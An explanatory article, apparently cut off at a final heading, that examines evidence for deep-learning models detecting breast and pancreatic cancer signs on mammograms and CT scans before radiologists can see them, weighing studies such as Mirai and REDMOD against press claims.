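# Deep-learning detection of early cancer signs that radiologists cannot see, and the evidence for it

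## What it means for a cancer sign to be invisible to a radiologist

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, search for cancer by eye. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large sets of examples, to look for it too. Some studies now report that these networks detect cancers on images that radiologists had read as normal. Three commercial AI systems flagged up to 19.7% of breast cancers six years before diagnosis, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026). BMJ Group, which publishes the journal *Gut*, reported in April 2026 that REDMOD, a Mayo Clinic model, found signs of pancreatic cancer on CT scans up to about three years before diagnosis.

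Both reports rely on images taken before diagnosis, which doctors usually read as normal at the time. A radiologist can miss a cancer on such an image for several reasons, some of them physical.

### What a mammogram and a CT scan record

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the compressed breast. Breast tissue removes some of the X-rays before they reach the detector, a process called attenuation. By the Lambert–Beer law, a beam of intensity I₀ that crosses a thickness t of tissue comes out with intensity I = I₀e^(−μt), where μ is the tissue's attenuation coefficient. Fat has a lower μ than glandular tissue, so fat looks dark and glandular tissue looks white. Cancer is harder to distinguish from glandular tissue. In *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part I)*, Fico, Di Grezia and colleagues (2023) describe the attenuation curves of glandular tissue and invasive ductal carcinoma, the most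 common breast cancer, as almost overlapping.

Contrast also depends on the tumour's size. If a tumour of thickness t replaces the same thickness of gland, and its attenuation coefficient is higher by Δμ, the signal behind it drops by the fraction 1 − e^(−Δμt). For small values of Δμt, this is roughly Δμt, so a tumour half as thick leaves about half the contrast. X-rays that scatter inside the breast reduce the contrast further, multiplying it by 1/(1 + S/P), where S and P are the numbers of scattered and unscattered photons that reach the detector.

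The picture is also flat, so glandular tissue above or below a tumour can hide it. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, a 2026 paper on mammography, calls this masking and adds that sometimes the only visible sign of a cancer is a distortion of the surrounding tissue. Because of masking, screening programmes usually take two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. Radiologists look for masses, distortions and microcalcifications, which are specks of calcium often only a few tens of microns across.

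A CT scan gives each point in a cross-section of the body a number in Hounsfield units, a scale of X-ray attenuation on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. When doctors suspect pancreatic cancer, they inject a contrast medium that brightens the healthy pancreas more than most tumours, so most tumours show as darker patches. Psar, Urban and colleagues (2021), in *Improvement of the Diagnosis of Isoattenuating Pancreatic Carcinomas by Defining Their Characteristics*, studied tumours that lack this visible contrast. They write that the naked eye generally misses a difference of less than 15 Hounsfield units, which is 4% of the 360-unit range from black to white on their display setting. Of their 173 patients with pancreatic cancer, 21 (12.1%) had tumours that differed from the surrounding pancreas by less than 15 units. In 20 of those 21, the scan still showed indirect signs, such as a widened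 or interrupted pancreatic duct. But these patients were scanned around the time of diagnosis, when their faint tumours already had a median size of 20 mm. A much younger tumour may produce neither a dark patch nor a blocked duct.

Software works on the stored numbers rather than the displayed greys. By averaging over thousands of points, it can pick up a difference of a few units that no eye would notice, provided the tumour has altered the tissue at all. This makes it plausible that software can detect signs humans cannot see, though each study still has to demonstrate it.

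### How a network arrives at a score

In *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022), Thijs Kooi of Lunit, a company that sells mammography software, describes the usual development cycle. Developers first collect images and, where needed, add labels such as whether the patient had cancer. They then split the images into training, validation and test sets.

The network is a chain of layers that multiply and add the pixel values, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out close to random, so the output is meaningless at first. In training, the computer runs an image through the network, compares the output (a number between 0 and 1) with the known outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, images with cancer tend to produce higher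 numbers. Nobody has to program in a description of a tumour, because the weights come to reflect whatever patterns in the training images went with the label.

Developers then check the network on the validation images, change the data or the design, and train again. Some of these changes directly affect the detection of early cancers. Kooi describes a breast model that did worse on small lesions because they produced smaller corrections during training. The developers gave small lesions more weight, and performance improved. Developers run the model on the test set and report the result only once it is good enough.

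The trained network outputs the AI score, which developers often rescale. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two models, one of them a Lunit product, on Norwegian screening mammograms. Both models give scores from 0 to 100 and mark suspicious areas on the image.

The meaning of a high score depends on how the training images were labeled. A detection model is trained on whether cancer is present in the image. A risk model is trained on whether doctors diagnosed cancer in the years after the image, so it can also learn traits of a healthy breast that make cancer more likely. Older risk tools used one preset feature, such as breast density, whereas newer ones use the entire mammogram, as The ASCO Post's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* explains.

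In radiomics, by contrast, software first outlines the organ and then computes many fixed measurements of its texture, shape and brightness, which a classifier combines into a score. The review *Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* describes one measurement that counts how often two given pixel brightnesses occur in a set spatial relationship, such as side by side. The counts are spread over more brightness pairs in mottled tissue than in smooth tissue, where most neighbours match. REDMOD is a radiomics model, while the breast result came from detection models that researchers ran on old mammograms, a task their training does not directly prepare them for.

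### From a score to a flag

Someone picks a threshold, and any score above it counts as a flag. Suppose that among 1,000 women, the reference standard, meaning the better test or the follow-up used to determine who had cancer, identifies 10 with cancer. At the chosen threshold, the software flags 7 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 women without cancer.

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the test flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it does not flag, here 891 of 990, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have cancer, here 7 of 106, or about 7%. The other 99 flagged women are false alarms, despite the 90% specificity, because cancer is rare in the group. Martiniussen and colleagues found a similar share of false alarms in real screening, where about 93% of flagged examinations are not cancer if the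 top 10% of scores count as positive.

Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Researchers use the AUC to describe a model without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The 1,000 women form 9,900 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, so an AUC of 0.8 would mean that the woman with cancer has the higher score in 7,920 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC doesn't account for how rare the cancer is, so a model with a high AUC can have a very low positive predictive value.

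### Overlooked, visible in hindsight, or occult

When a cancer is found after a normal reading, there are three possible situations. The sign may have been plain and the radiologist overlooked it. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* (Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes misperception, where the radiologist does not notice the lesion, from misinterpretation, where the radiologist or a consensus meeting considers it but dismisses it. In other cases the sign is visible only in hindsight, such as a faint density or a few specks that also occur in healthy breasts and draw attention only once the reviewer knows where the tumour grew. Or the sign may be visually occult, meaning that radiologists find nothing even when they know where to look. A more attentive radiologist could have caught an overlooked lesion, so software would be using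 information that the human eye cannot get from the image only when it detects occult signs.

To tell these situations apart, researchers use an informed review, in which radiologists reread the old image knowing where the cancer later appeared. The method comes from quality control. *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (Perry, Broeders and colleagues, 2006) describes it for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. At least three radiologists classify the old mammogram blind, then classify it again beside the mammogram taken at diagnosis, and the majority decides. A faint sign counts only if it lies exactly where the cancer grew.

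The guidelines name three main outcomes (true interval cancer, minimal signs, false negative) and suggest splitting minimal signs in two. Martiniussen and colleagues apply the resulting four classes to screen-detected cancers, those found because a screening image led to further tests. The last column below shows how their reviewers classified 26 mammograms, taken four years before diagnosis, on which the Lunit model had marked the right place.

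| Review class | What reviewers find at the cancer site on the earlier image | Sense of "invisible" | Mammograms (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negative | Nothing | Occult even to informed review | 13 |
| Minimal sign non-specific | A non-specific finding; recall not probable | Visible only in hindsight | 10 |
| Minimal sign significant | A subtle finding that would not necessarily justify recall | Visible only in hindsight | 2 |
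| False negative | An obvious finding | Overlooked at the time | 1 |

Martiniussen and colleagues summarise this as 89% true negative or minimal sign non-specific. That is a fair summary for recall, since few radiologists would have called these women back. But it doesn't show how many of the cancers were invisible, because it combines mammograms with no visible sign and those with a minimal one. The reviewers could point to something on 10 of the 26 mammograms.

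The proportions vary with the cancers reviewed. Hovda and colleagues reviewed 1,225 screen-detected cancers from across Norway and found nothing on the previous mammogram in 46%, minimal signs in 32% and an obvious finding in 22%. They add that a visible finding on the earlier image does not necessarily mean screening failed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found no abnormality in retrospect in 82 of 119 interval cancers (68.9%) from a Swiss programme.

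These classifications also depend on the review procedure. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) had five outside radiologists review examinations from a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images of thin slices of the breast. The panel classified 60 of 110 examinations from before a cancer diagnosis as true negative. It classified 53 of those 60 without rechecking the images against the cancer's known location, because all five radiologists had scored them normal in the blind round. For most of these examinations, "true negative" therefore means that five readers missed the cancer, which is weaker evidence that it was invisible than if they had looked again knowing its location and still seen nothing.

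Blind reading can also overstate how often radiologists saw the cancer. In the same study, for 42.9% of the examinations that came before a cancer at the next screening, at least two of the five radiologists gave a score of "probably benign" or worse. The figure was 47.8% for examinations from women whose next screening was normal. A mild suspicion in a blind reading is therefore poor evidence that the radiologist saw the cancer.

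Sources use "occult" differently. The European guidelines reserve it for a cancer that does not show even on the mammogram at diagnosis. The REDMOD paper, which has "visually occult" in its title, applies the term to scans taken months or years before diagnosis.

### Five claims in one headline

A headline about AI and invisible cancer usually combines five claims that need different evidence. The narrowest is that the score predicts later cancer, which a study of old images with reliable follow-up can establish. The score has to do better than chance. A random score set to 90% specificity would flag 10% of future cancers, so the baseline for the 19.7% in the breast announcement is 10% rather than zero.

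A score that predicts cancer may not do so by detecting changes the cancer has made. It may instead reflect dense breast tissue, which raises the risk of cancer but is not a tumour. It may also reflect a shortcut in the training data, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the study but is not a sign of disease, such as the look of images from a hospital that sees more cancer patients. One check is to compare the place the software marked with the site of the later tumour. In the Norwegian study, the two models had marked the right place in at least one view in 61% and 57% of the cases they had flagged four years ahead. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the Swedish team behind the breast announcement acknowledged that it had not made this comparison.

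Mayo Clinic quotes the radiologist Ajit Goenka, senior author of the REDMOD study, as saying that the model can "identify the signature of cancer from a normal-appearing pancreas". But according to BMJ Group, radiologists in the same study flagged 39% of the cancers that were diagnosed later. Unless many of those flags were guesses, some of the "normal-appearing" pancreases had signs of cancer that at least some radiologists could see.

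Whether a test has few enough false alarms to be usable depends on who gets it. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, an October 2026 review, warns that researchers routinely conflate identifying a higher-risk group, screening that group, finding early disease and confirming a diagnosis. It recommends reporting performance at the prevalence doctors would see in practice, which for pancreatic cancer is low even among people at raised risk.

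The last claim is that acting on the flag helps patients. In the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, Goenka says a flag could lead to closer surveillance, molecular imaging, or an endoscopic ultrasound with tissue sampling. People without cancer would go through these steps too, and an earlier diagnosis helps only if treatment then works better. Old scans cannot show whether acting on the flag helps, because no doctor acted on it at the time. Mayo Clinic is taking the model into a prospective study, AI-PACED, which combines AI analysis of routine scans with follow-up of people at elevated risk and records false positives and clinical outcomes.

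## Mammograms taken years before a breast cancer diagnosis

Breast screening programmes are well suited to testing whether a deep-learning score predicts cancer, because they take mammograms of the same healthy women every year or two and keep the files. When one of these women develops cancer, researchers can run current software on her earlier mammograms that radiologists read as normal.

Researchers first use hospital records or a cancer registry to find out which women later developed breast cancer. They then run a finished model on all the stored mammograms and compare those women's scores with the scores of women who stayed cancer-free, separately for images taken two, four or six years before diagnosis. Nobody saw the scores when the mammograms were taken, so the scores could not affect who got further tests. The work is also quick. One Norwegian team scored 14 years of mammograms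 in about six months.

"Six years before diagnosis" means six years before a radiologist or the woman herself found the cancer, and a radiologist could sometimes have found it earlier. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–30% of screen-detected and interval cancers had visible signs on earlier mammograms, so some early flags will mark lesions that a radiologist overlooked.

### Three screening rounds in Norway

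In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (2024), the Norwegian team of Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues tested Lunit's detection model, INSIGHT MMG, on mammograms from BreastScreen Norway. This national programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and two radiologists read each examination. Lunit provided the software but had no access to the data and no part in the study.

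The cohort consisted of 116,495 women who had attended at least three consecutive rounds, with no cancer found in the first two. Radiologists found cancer at the third round in 1,265, and another 342 developed an interval cancer in the following 24 months. The other 114,888 remained free of breast cancer for those 24 months. Few cancers are likely to have been missed in this group, because Norwegian law requires doctors to report every cancer and the national registry holds 98.8% of breast cancers. The first-round images were taken about four years before diagnosis for the screen-detected cancers and four to six years before for the interval cancers.

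The software scores each view from 0 to 100. The team used the higher of a breast's two view scores as the breast score, and the highest of all four as the examination score. The table gives mean breast scores with medians in brackets, followed by AUCs for the examination score.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast that developed a screen-detected cancer | 19.2 (3.7) | 30.8 (12.3) | 82.7 (96.4) |
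| Opposite breast of the same women | 9.5 (1.2) | 8.2 (0.8) | 5.0 (0.1) |
| Cancer-free women, both breasts | 7.1 (1.1) | 6.7 (0.9) | 6.4 (0.8) |
| AUC, screen-detected cancer against no cancer | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| AUC, interval cancer against no cancer | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The 0.97 measures how well the software agrees with radiologists about cancers they had already found on the same images, so it is not a predictive result. The results for predicting screen-detected cancers are 0.64 and 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5.

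For the interval cancers, radiologists had either passed the third-round image as normal or found no cancer on further examination. The software still reached an AUC of 0.78 on these images, so it gave many of these women high scores up to two years before diagnosis.

In the first round, four years before the cancer was detected at screening, the mean score in the affected breast was 19.2 out of 100, compared with 7.1 in cancer-free women. But the median was only 3.7, which is within the range of the middle half of cancer-free women (0.2 to 5.6). A quarter of the affected breasts scored above 26.1, which raised the mean, so the software gave an early warning for some cancers but not for most.

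Women later diagnosed with cancer had higher mean scores in both breasts in the first round. Compared with cancer-free women, the affected breast scored 12.1 points higher and the opposite breast 2.4 points higher, although the opposite breast had no diagnosed tumour except in a few women with cancer in both. By this rough estimate, about a fifth of the excess was common to both breasts. Age may explain part of that shared excess, since the women with screen-detected cancer were on average two years older at the first round (58.5 against 56.4). Gjesvik and colleagues add that their breasts may have been denser. Neither age nor density would raise the score in only one breast.

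The team also tried a much stricter threshold, counting only the top 1% of examination scores as positive. In the first round this flagged 73 of the 1,607 women who developed cancer (4.5%) and 849 of the 114,888 who did not (0.7%). Women who later developed cancer were about six times as likely to be flagged, and 8% of the flagged women developed cancer. In the second round, 15% of the flagged women did. The stricter threshold makes a flag more reliable but misses over 95% of the cancers in the first round and over 90% in the second.

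Gjesvik and colleagues conclude that the software matched or exceeded established risk calculators, which use answers about age, family history and similar factors. They quote AUCs from 0.56 to 0.71 for three such calculators, and the software's 0.64 falls within the range for each. The comparison is loose because those figures come from studies of other women. Still, it is notable that a program built for another purpose did about as well from the image alone.

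### Three commercial systems on Swedish mammograms

The study behind the June 2026 headlines, published in *Radiology* by Sarah Hickman, Fredrik Strand and colleagues, applied the same design to three systems. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study*, identifies them as Vara 2.1, MammoScreen 2.1.0 and Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.7.2, the same Lunit version that the Norwegian team used. The researchers analyzed 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 women in four Swedish regions, taken between 2008 and 2019. Because each system has its own scale, they converted the scores to percentile ranks and compared the systems at 90% specificity.

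The ranges below cover the three systems and combine figures from Hall, epocrates' *AI detects early breast cancer signs up to six years before Dx* (2026) and AuntMinnie's *AI may provide early breast cancer alerts from mammograms*. The AUCs are for two-year bands (5–6, 3–4 and 1–2 years before diagnosis), and the last column shows how well measured breast density performed alone.

| Years before diagnosis | Future cancers flagged at 90% specificity | AUC, AI systems | AUC, breast density |
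|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7–17.0% | – | – |
| 6 | 19.0–19.7% | 0.60–0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 23.3–25.2% | 0.67–0.70 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 35.4–39.3% | 0.72–0.76 | 0.62 |

These AUCs are close to the Norwegian ones, which is reassuring because the two teams worked in different countries and chose their cases differently. The three systems also perform similarly at six years, so what they detect is not specific to one company's product.

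The 19.7% flagged at six years is about twice the 10% that a random score would flag at this specificity. Strand has said the result shows that about 20% of breast cancers have signs "already visible to AI" around six years before diagnosis, but that figure includes cancers flagged by chance. If a share s of future cancers had a sign that always triggered a flag, and the rest were flagged at the same 10% rate as healthy women, then s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.197, which makes s about 11%. The same calculation gives 17% at four years and 33% at two. This is a simplification, because real signs vary in strength, but 11% is a fairer estimate than 20% of the share of cancers whose signs the software detected at six years.

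RSNA's press release was also confusing. In it, RSNA explained specificity as "distinguishing between a true positive and a true negative result" and reported that the systems achieved 90% specificity "in up to 19.7% of individuals". Specificity concerns only people without cancer. The researchers fixed it at 90% when they set the threshold, and it was the same at every interval. The 19.7% is the sensitivity. Someone who reads the release literally could wrongly conclude that the software was 90% accurate for a fifth of the women.

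Researchers enriched the Swedish cohort with cancer patients, so 38.5% of the women in it had a breast cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.4% in the Norwegian cohort. Enrichment need not distort sensitivity or specificity, but it makes the proportion of flagged women who have cancer much higher than it would be in practice. Among 10,000 women with the Swedish share of cancers, a test with 19.7% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 758 of the 3,850 women with cancer and 615 of the others, so 55% of the flagged women would have cancer. With the Norwegian share, it would flag 28 of 140 women with cancer and 986 of the others, and the proportion would fall to about 3%.

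Individual scores were also noisy. According to epocrates, some women crossed the threshold at one screening and dropped back below it at a later one. Hickman and colleagues suggest that requiring a sustained change across two screenings could limit false alarms. With screening every two years, though, waiting for the second score would use up much of the early warning.

### How Mirai turns four views into a yearly risk

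The Norwegian and Swedish teams used detection models for a task the models were not trained to do. Mirai, by contrast, is a risk model, developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Massachusetts General Hospital and elsewhere. Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021) describe its four parts, which work in sequence, in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*.

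The input is the standard set of four images, two views of each breast. The first part of the model, the image encoder, is a network that turns each view separately into a vector, a long list of numbers summarising the patterns in that view. The same encoder processes all four views, so it treats a pattern the same way in either breast.

The second part, the image aggregator, merges the four vectors, each labeled with the view it came from, into one vector for the whole examination. It is a transformer, a type of network that learns how much weight to give each input based on the others. The merged vector holds whatever helped to predict cancer in the training data, and no number in the model up to this point stands for a lesion or for breast density.

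The third part uses that vector to estimate the facts that a conventional risk calculator requires, such as age, weight and hormonal history. Hospitals that have recorded these facts can enter them, and others can use the estimates with little loss of accuracy. On the Massachusetts test images, the five-year AUC was 0.76 either way.

The last part, the additive-hazard layer, estimates a woman's risk of cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. According to MIT News, the network predicts the risk at each time point as an extension of the risk at the one before. The score for year k is b + h₁ + h₂ + … + h_k, where b is a starting value and the yearly additions h are never negative. The model then converts each score to a probability. Five separate models could give a woman a higher risk over two years than over five, which is impossible. The running sum prevents this because it never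 decreases. The layer also lets the model learn from women with incomplete records. A woman known to be cancer-free for three years contributes to the training for years one to three but not for years four and five.

Yala and colleagues trained Mirai on 210,819 examinations from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, and counted an examination as positive if a confirmed cancer followed within five years. That definition includes cancers that were already visible. Radiologists had requested additional imaging at the time for 1,579 (29%) of the 5,379 positive training examinations. Mirai therefore learned partly from findings that radiologists had noticed, and a high score can mean that the image already shows a suspicious lesion.

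During training, an opposing network also tried to identify the type of mammography machine from Mirai's internal numbers, and the training pushed Mirai towards numbers that revealed this as little as possible. A classifier could identify the machine from the risk score with an AUC of 0.76 without this step and 0.50, no better than guessing, with it. This result covers only machines in the training data. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* has since compared Mirai with three other risk models on British screening images.

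On the Massachusetts test images, the radiologists' assessments were better than Mirai at identifying women who developed cancer within one year (AUC 0.92 against 0.84), but Mirai was better over five years (0.76 against 0.62). The five-year figures include cancers found straight after the mammogram, so Yala and colleagues also ran an analysis that excluded cancers diagnosed within six months. In that analysis, Mirai flagged 41.5% of the examinations that came before a cancer, at a specificity of 85.6%. Random flagging at that specificity would catch 14.4%. Tyrer-Cuzick, a widely used risk calculator, flagged 22.9% at almost the same specificity.

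### A risk score that rises over six years

Constance Lehman, a radiologist at Harvard Medical School and a co-senior author of the Mirai paper, led a 2026 study that applied Mirai to a series of mammograms from each woman instead of a single one. The study, also in *Radiology*, covered six imaging sites between 2009 and 2019. It included 817 women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of the last mammogram in their series and 53,197 who stayed cancer-free. Each series included that last mammogram and up to six earlier ones, for a total of 158,807 mammograms.

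The median five-year risk score rose from 2.1 to 6.6 over six years in the women who developed cancer, while it stayed between 1.8 and 2.2 in the cancer-free women. A statistical model estimated that scores rose by 1.13 points a year in the first group and 0.09 in the second. In RSNA's press release on the study, Lehman concluded that "signals, invisible to the human eye, in the image alone can predict future risk".

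The early part of the rise looks much smaller in the year-by-year medians. AuntMinnie's *Mirai shows changes over time for breast cancer prediction* (2025) lists them from an earlier presentation of the study. For the women who developed cancer, the median was 2.1 at five to six years before the last mammogram, then 2.3, 2.8, 2.7 and 3.2, and 6.6 on the last mammogram. It rose by about 1.1 points in the first four years, or less than 0.3 a year, and more than three quarters of the total rise came in the final step. Radiologists or their colleagues found 83% of the cancers through that last screening, so the final value mostly reflects cancers that were visible by then.

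Five to six years before diagnosis, the median scores were 2.1 and 1.8. In a cohort of 54,000 women, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.3 points is of little help in telling one woman from another. One patient in the study, for example, scored 2.0 in 2015, 2.1 in 2018, 3.4 in 2019 and 3.6 in 2021. Her score then jumped to 15.3 in 2022, when a new mass appeared on the mammogram.

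Nor can rising scores alone bear out the word "invisible", which would take an informed review of the same images.

ReachMD's *Longitudinal Mammographic Deep Learning Risk Scores Track Future Cancer* (2026) describes further limits of the study. All six sites belong to one health system and use one manufacturer's machines. Some of the women may also have had other examinations in Mirai's training data. That could inflate the result, because a network that has learned to link one woman's breast pattern with cancer may score her other mammograms higher for that reason alone. The team did not test any score threshold for action.

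The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, already sets such a threshold. Its 2026 guidelines recommend that women from the age of 35 with a five-year risk score above 1.7% consider an MRI scan in addition to a yearly mammogram. If Mirai's scores can be read as percentages, as Yala and colleagues read them, more than half of the cancer-free women in Lehman's study were above that threshold at every point.

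Lehman has a commercial interest in the subject because she founded the company Clairity in 2020 and is its chief executive. Its product, Clairity Breast, produces a five-year risk score from a screening mammogram, and the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised it, as AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* reported. The company had closed a $43 million funding round by the time she became chief executive, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity founder Connie Lehman to become CEO*. Lehman led the study, helped to build Mirai, the model it tested, and sells a similar product, which is a reason to want the result from an independent team. Mirai's code is public, so anyone with suitable images can repeat the study.

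### An early lesion or a breast at higher risk

In studies from Norway, Sweden and the United States, scores on mammograms predicted breast cancer some years ahead, modestly at four to six years and better at two. The studies don't establish why. A high score on an old image may come from a small cancer that was already there, a benign or precancerous change that makes cancer more likely, or healthy tissue in which cancers are more likely to grow. A radiologist would want to look again at a suspected lesion, but a woman with high-risk tissue has nothing to biopsy and would at most get more frequent or different screening.

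Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to compare the two kinds of model on the same images, in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*. They ran four models on 20,187 Swedish examinations: the risk model Mirai, the detection model that won a 2023 competition, and ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara Detection and Transpara Risk. Transpara Risk combines the detection score with breast density and a score for tissue texture. Its developers trained it only on mammograms that radiologists had read as normal, so that it would not learn mainly from visible cancers.

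On mammograms taken up to seven years before a diagnosis, excluding the last screening round before it, Transpara Detection, which was trained to find lesions, predicted cancer about as well as Mirai, which was trained to predict future cancer. Their AUCs were 0.70 and 0.71, a difference that chance could explain. Transpara Risk did best, at 0.74. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that Mirai relies heavily on lesion-like spots, and suggest that its training on visible cancers may lead it to overlook subtler patterns in the tissue.

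The results were similar for interval cancers. At 90% specificity, both Transpara models flagged 84 of 217, which Wang and colleagues take to suggest that some of these women already had signs of a lesion. The risk model alone flagged another 24, the detection model alone flagged 5, and neither flagged the remaining 104. Texture and density therefore contributed something, but less than the lesion score did.

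However, a lesion-like spot may be benign. Wang and colleagues point out that benign breast disease raises the risk of later cancer, so a detection model can correctly predict cancer by marking a benign lump or a cluster of calcium specks. Researchers who ran an earlier outside test of Mirai suggested that precancerous changes might be an important factor in the model's performance, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer*.

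Differences between a woman's two breasts give a little evidence about what the software is detecting. In Norway, the gap between the left and right scores predicted cancer about as well as the examination score did (an AUC of 0.63 against 0.64 in the first round). In 2024 another team built AsymMirai, a simplified version of Mirai that relies only on local differences between the two breasts. Diagnostic Imaging reports that it reached a five-year AUC of 0.66 on 210,067 mammograms, against 0.71 for Mirai itself. Traits that affect both breasts alike, such as age or overall density, cannot produce these differences, so much of the signal must be local. But a local sign may still be benign, or in a different part of the breast from the later tumour. A score for a whole breast cannot show whether either is the case, so Martiniussen and colleagues checked the software's marks against the place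 where the cancer grew.

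## CT scans read as normal before pancreatic or lung cancer was found

Few people without symptoms have regular abdominal scans, so early images of pancreatic cancer come from patients who happened to have a CT scan for another reason in the years before their diagnosis. The Mayo Clinic team behind REDMOD, led by Sovanlal Mukherjee and Ajit Goenka, collected 219 of these scans from several hospitals and published the results in *Gut* in April 2026 as *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*. Radiologists had originally read all 219 scans as free of a pancreatic mass or other suspicious features. According to BMJ Group, 87 dated from 3 to 12 months before the diagnosis, 76 from 12 to 24 months, and 56 from more than 24 months, up to about three years.

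Many smokers and former smokers have yearly lung cancer screening scans, and radiologists usually have a visible nodule to follow. Researchers can therefore test how much of a lung model's score comes from a spot that a radiologist can see, which they cannot easily do with REDMOD.

### How REDMOD computes its score

REDMOD first uses a neural network to outline the pancreas on each slice of the scan. The stacked outlines form a three-dimensional volume, and the software analyzes only what is inside it.

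The next step, wavelet filtering, separates coarse patterns from fine ones. In its simplest form, the filter replaces the values of two neighbouring points with their average and difference, so 100 and 104 Hounsfield units become 102 and 4. The averages form a smoothed copy of the image, and the differences form a copy with only fine detail. Doing this along all three axes gives eight filtered copies, and repeating it on the smoothed copy brings out patterns at a larger scale. Two pancreases with the same average brightness can look quite different in the detail copies.

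The software then computes 968 measurements of brightness and texture from the original and filtered images. With only 156 cancer scans to train on, a classifier given all 968 would find many that matched the diagnosis by chance. The team cut them to 40 using minimum redundancy maximum relevance, which favours measurements associated with the diagnosis and penalises those that overlap with ones already chosen. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*, 90% of the chosen measurements came from the filtered images. The AUC was 0.82 with filtering and 0.74 without it.

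The training set also had 813 control scans, from people who did not develop the disease. A classifier that called every scan normal would have been right 84% of the time, so training on the unbalanced data favors a model that misses cancers. The team therefore balanced the two groups with synthetic cancer examples. The usual method takes the measurements x of a real case and x′ of a similar case, and creates a new point between them, x + λ(x′ − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. This adds no new patients, so the cancer examples still reflect only the variety found in 156 scans.

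Two kinds of classifier then produce the score together. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and can pick up combinations of measurements that a weighted sum misses. The score needed to raise a flag is adjustable.

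### REDMOD against two radiologists

The team tested the finished model, REDMOD, on a separate set of 63 prediagnostic scans and 430 controls. At its default threshold, it flagged 46 of the 63 cancers (73.0%) with a specificity of 81.1%. The median interval between scan and diagnosis was 475 days. Two abdominal radiologists who read the same scans without knowing the outcomes had a pooled sensitivity of 38.9% (49 of 126 readings). Press coverage called them experts. Hall (2026), in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*, reports that they had three years of experience after residency.

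The radiologists' specificity was 92.2%, according to Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*, so they flagged 7.8% of the healthy pancreases. If they had only been guessing, they would have flagged about 7.8% of the cancers too, but they flagged 38.9%, five times as many. The chance correction applied above to the Swedish mammograms gives s + 0.078(1 − s) = 0.389, which makes s about 34%. By this estimate, about a third of the cancers that the study calls visually occult showed something a radiologist could notice without being told where to look. This is possible under the study's definition, because AGA reports that a cancer counted as occult if experts could discern no mass on a second review, and a pancreas without a mass can still have a slightly widened duct.

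REDMOD also flagged scans more readily than the radiologists did, raising false alarms on 18.9% of the controls, more than twice their rate. If the radiologists had also flagged a random 12% of the scans they had passed as normal, their specificity would have fallen to REDMOD's 81.1% and their sensitivity would have risen to about 46%. At equal specificity, REDMOD's lead in sensitivity is therefore at most 27 percentage points instead of 34. That is still a large lead on scans where radiologists do poorly.

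The ASCO Post gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.83 for the AUC, which understates the uncertainty. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives roughly 0.75 to 0.89 for 63 cancers and 430 controls. The published interval probably describes how much the result varied between repeated calculations on the same patients, and is a poor guide to how much it would vary with new ones. The interval for sensitivity, 60.0% to 78.7%, is more realistic.

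The most quoted result is for scans taken more than 24 months before diagnosis, of which REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists 23%. REDMOD's sensitivity was 75% in both shorter lead-time bands and 73% overall, which implies that only about 18 of the 63 test scans were taken more than 24 months before diagnosis. With 18 patients, one more or one fewer detection shifts the 68% figure by more than five points, and a 95% interval around it runs from about 46% to 90%. The authors cautioned that there were few cases at the longer lead times.

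REDMOD also had two outside tests, on 539 people from several hospitals and on 80 scans from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. It correctly cleared 81.3% of the first group and 87.5% of the second. Neither group included prediagnostic cancers, so the tests measured only specificity. They show that the false-alarm rate does not rise sharply on scans from elsewhere. REDMOD's 73% detection rate for early cancers remains untested at other hospitals.

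### Cancer, age or something else in the gland

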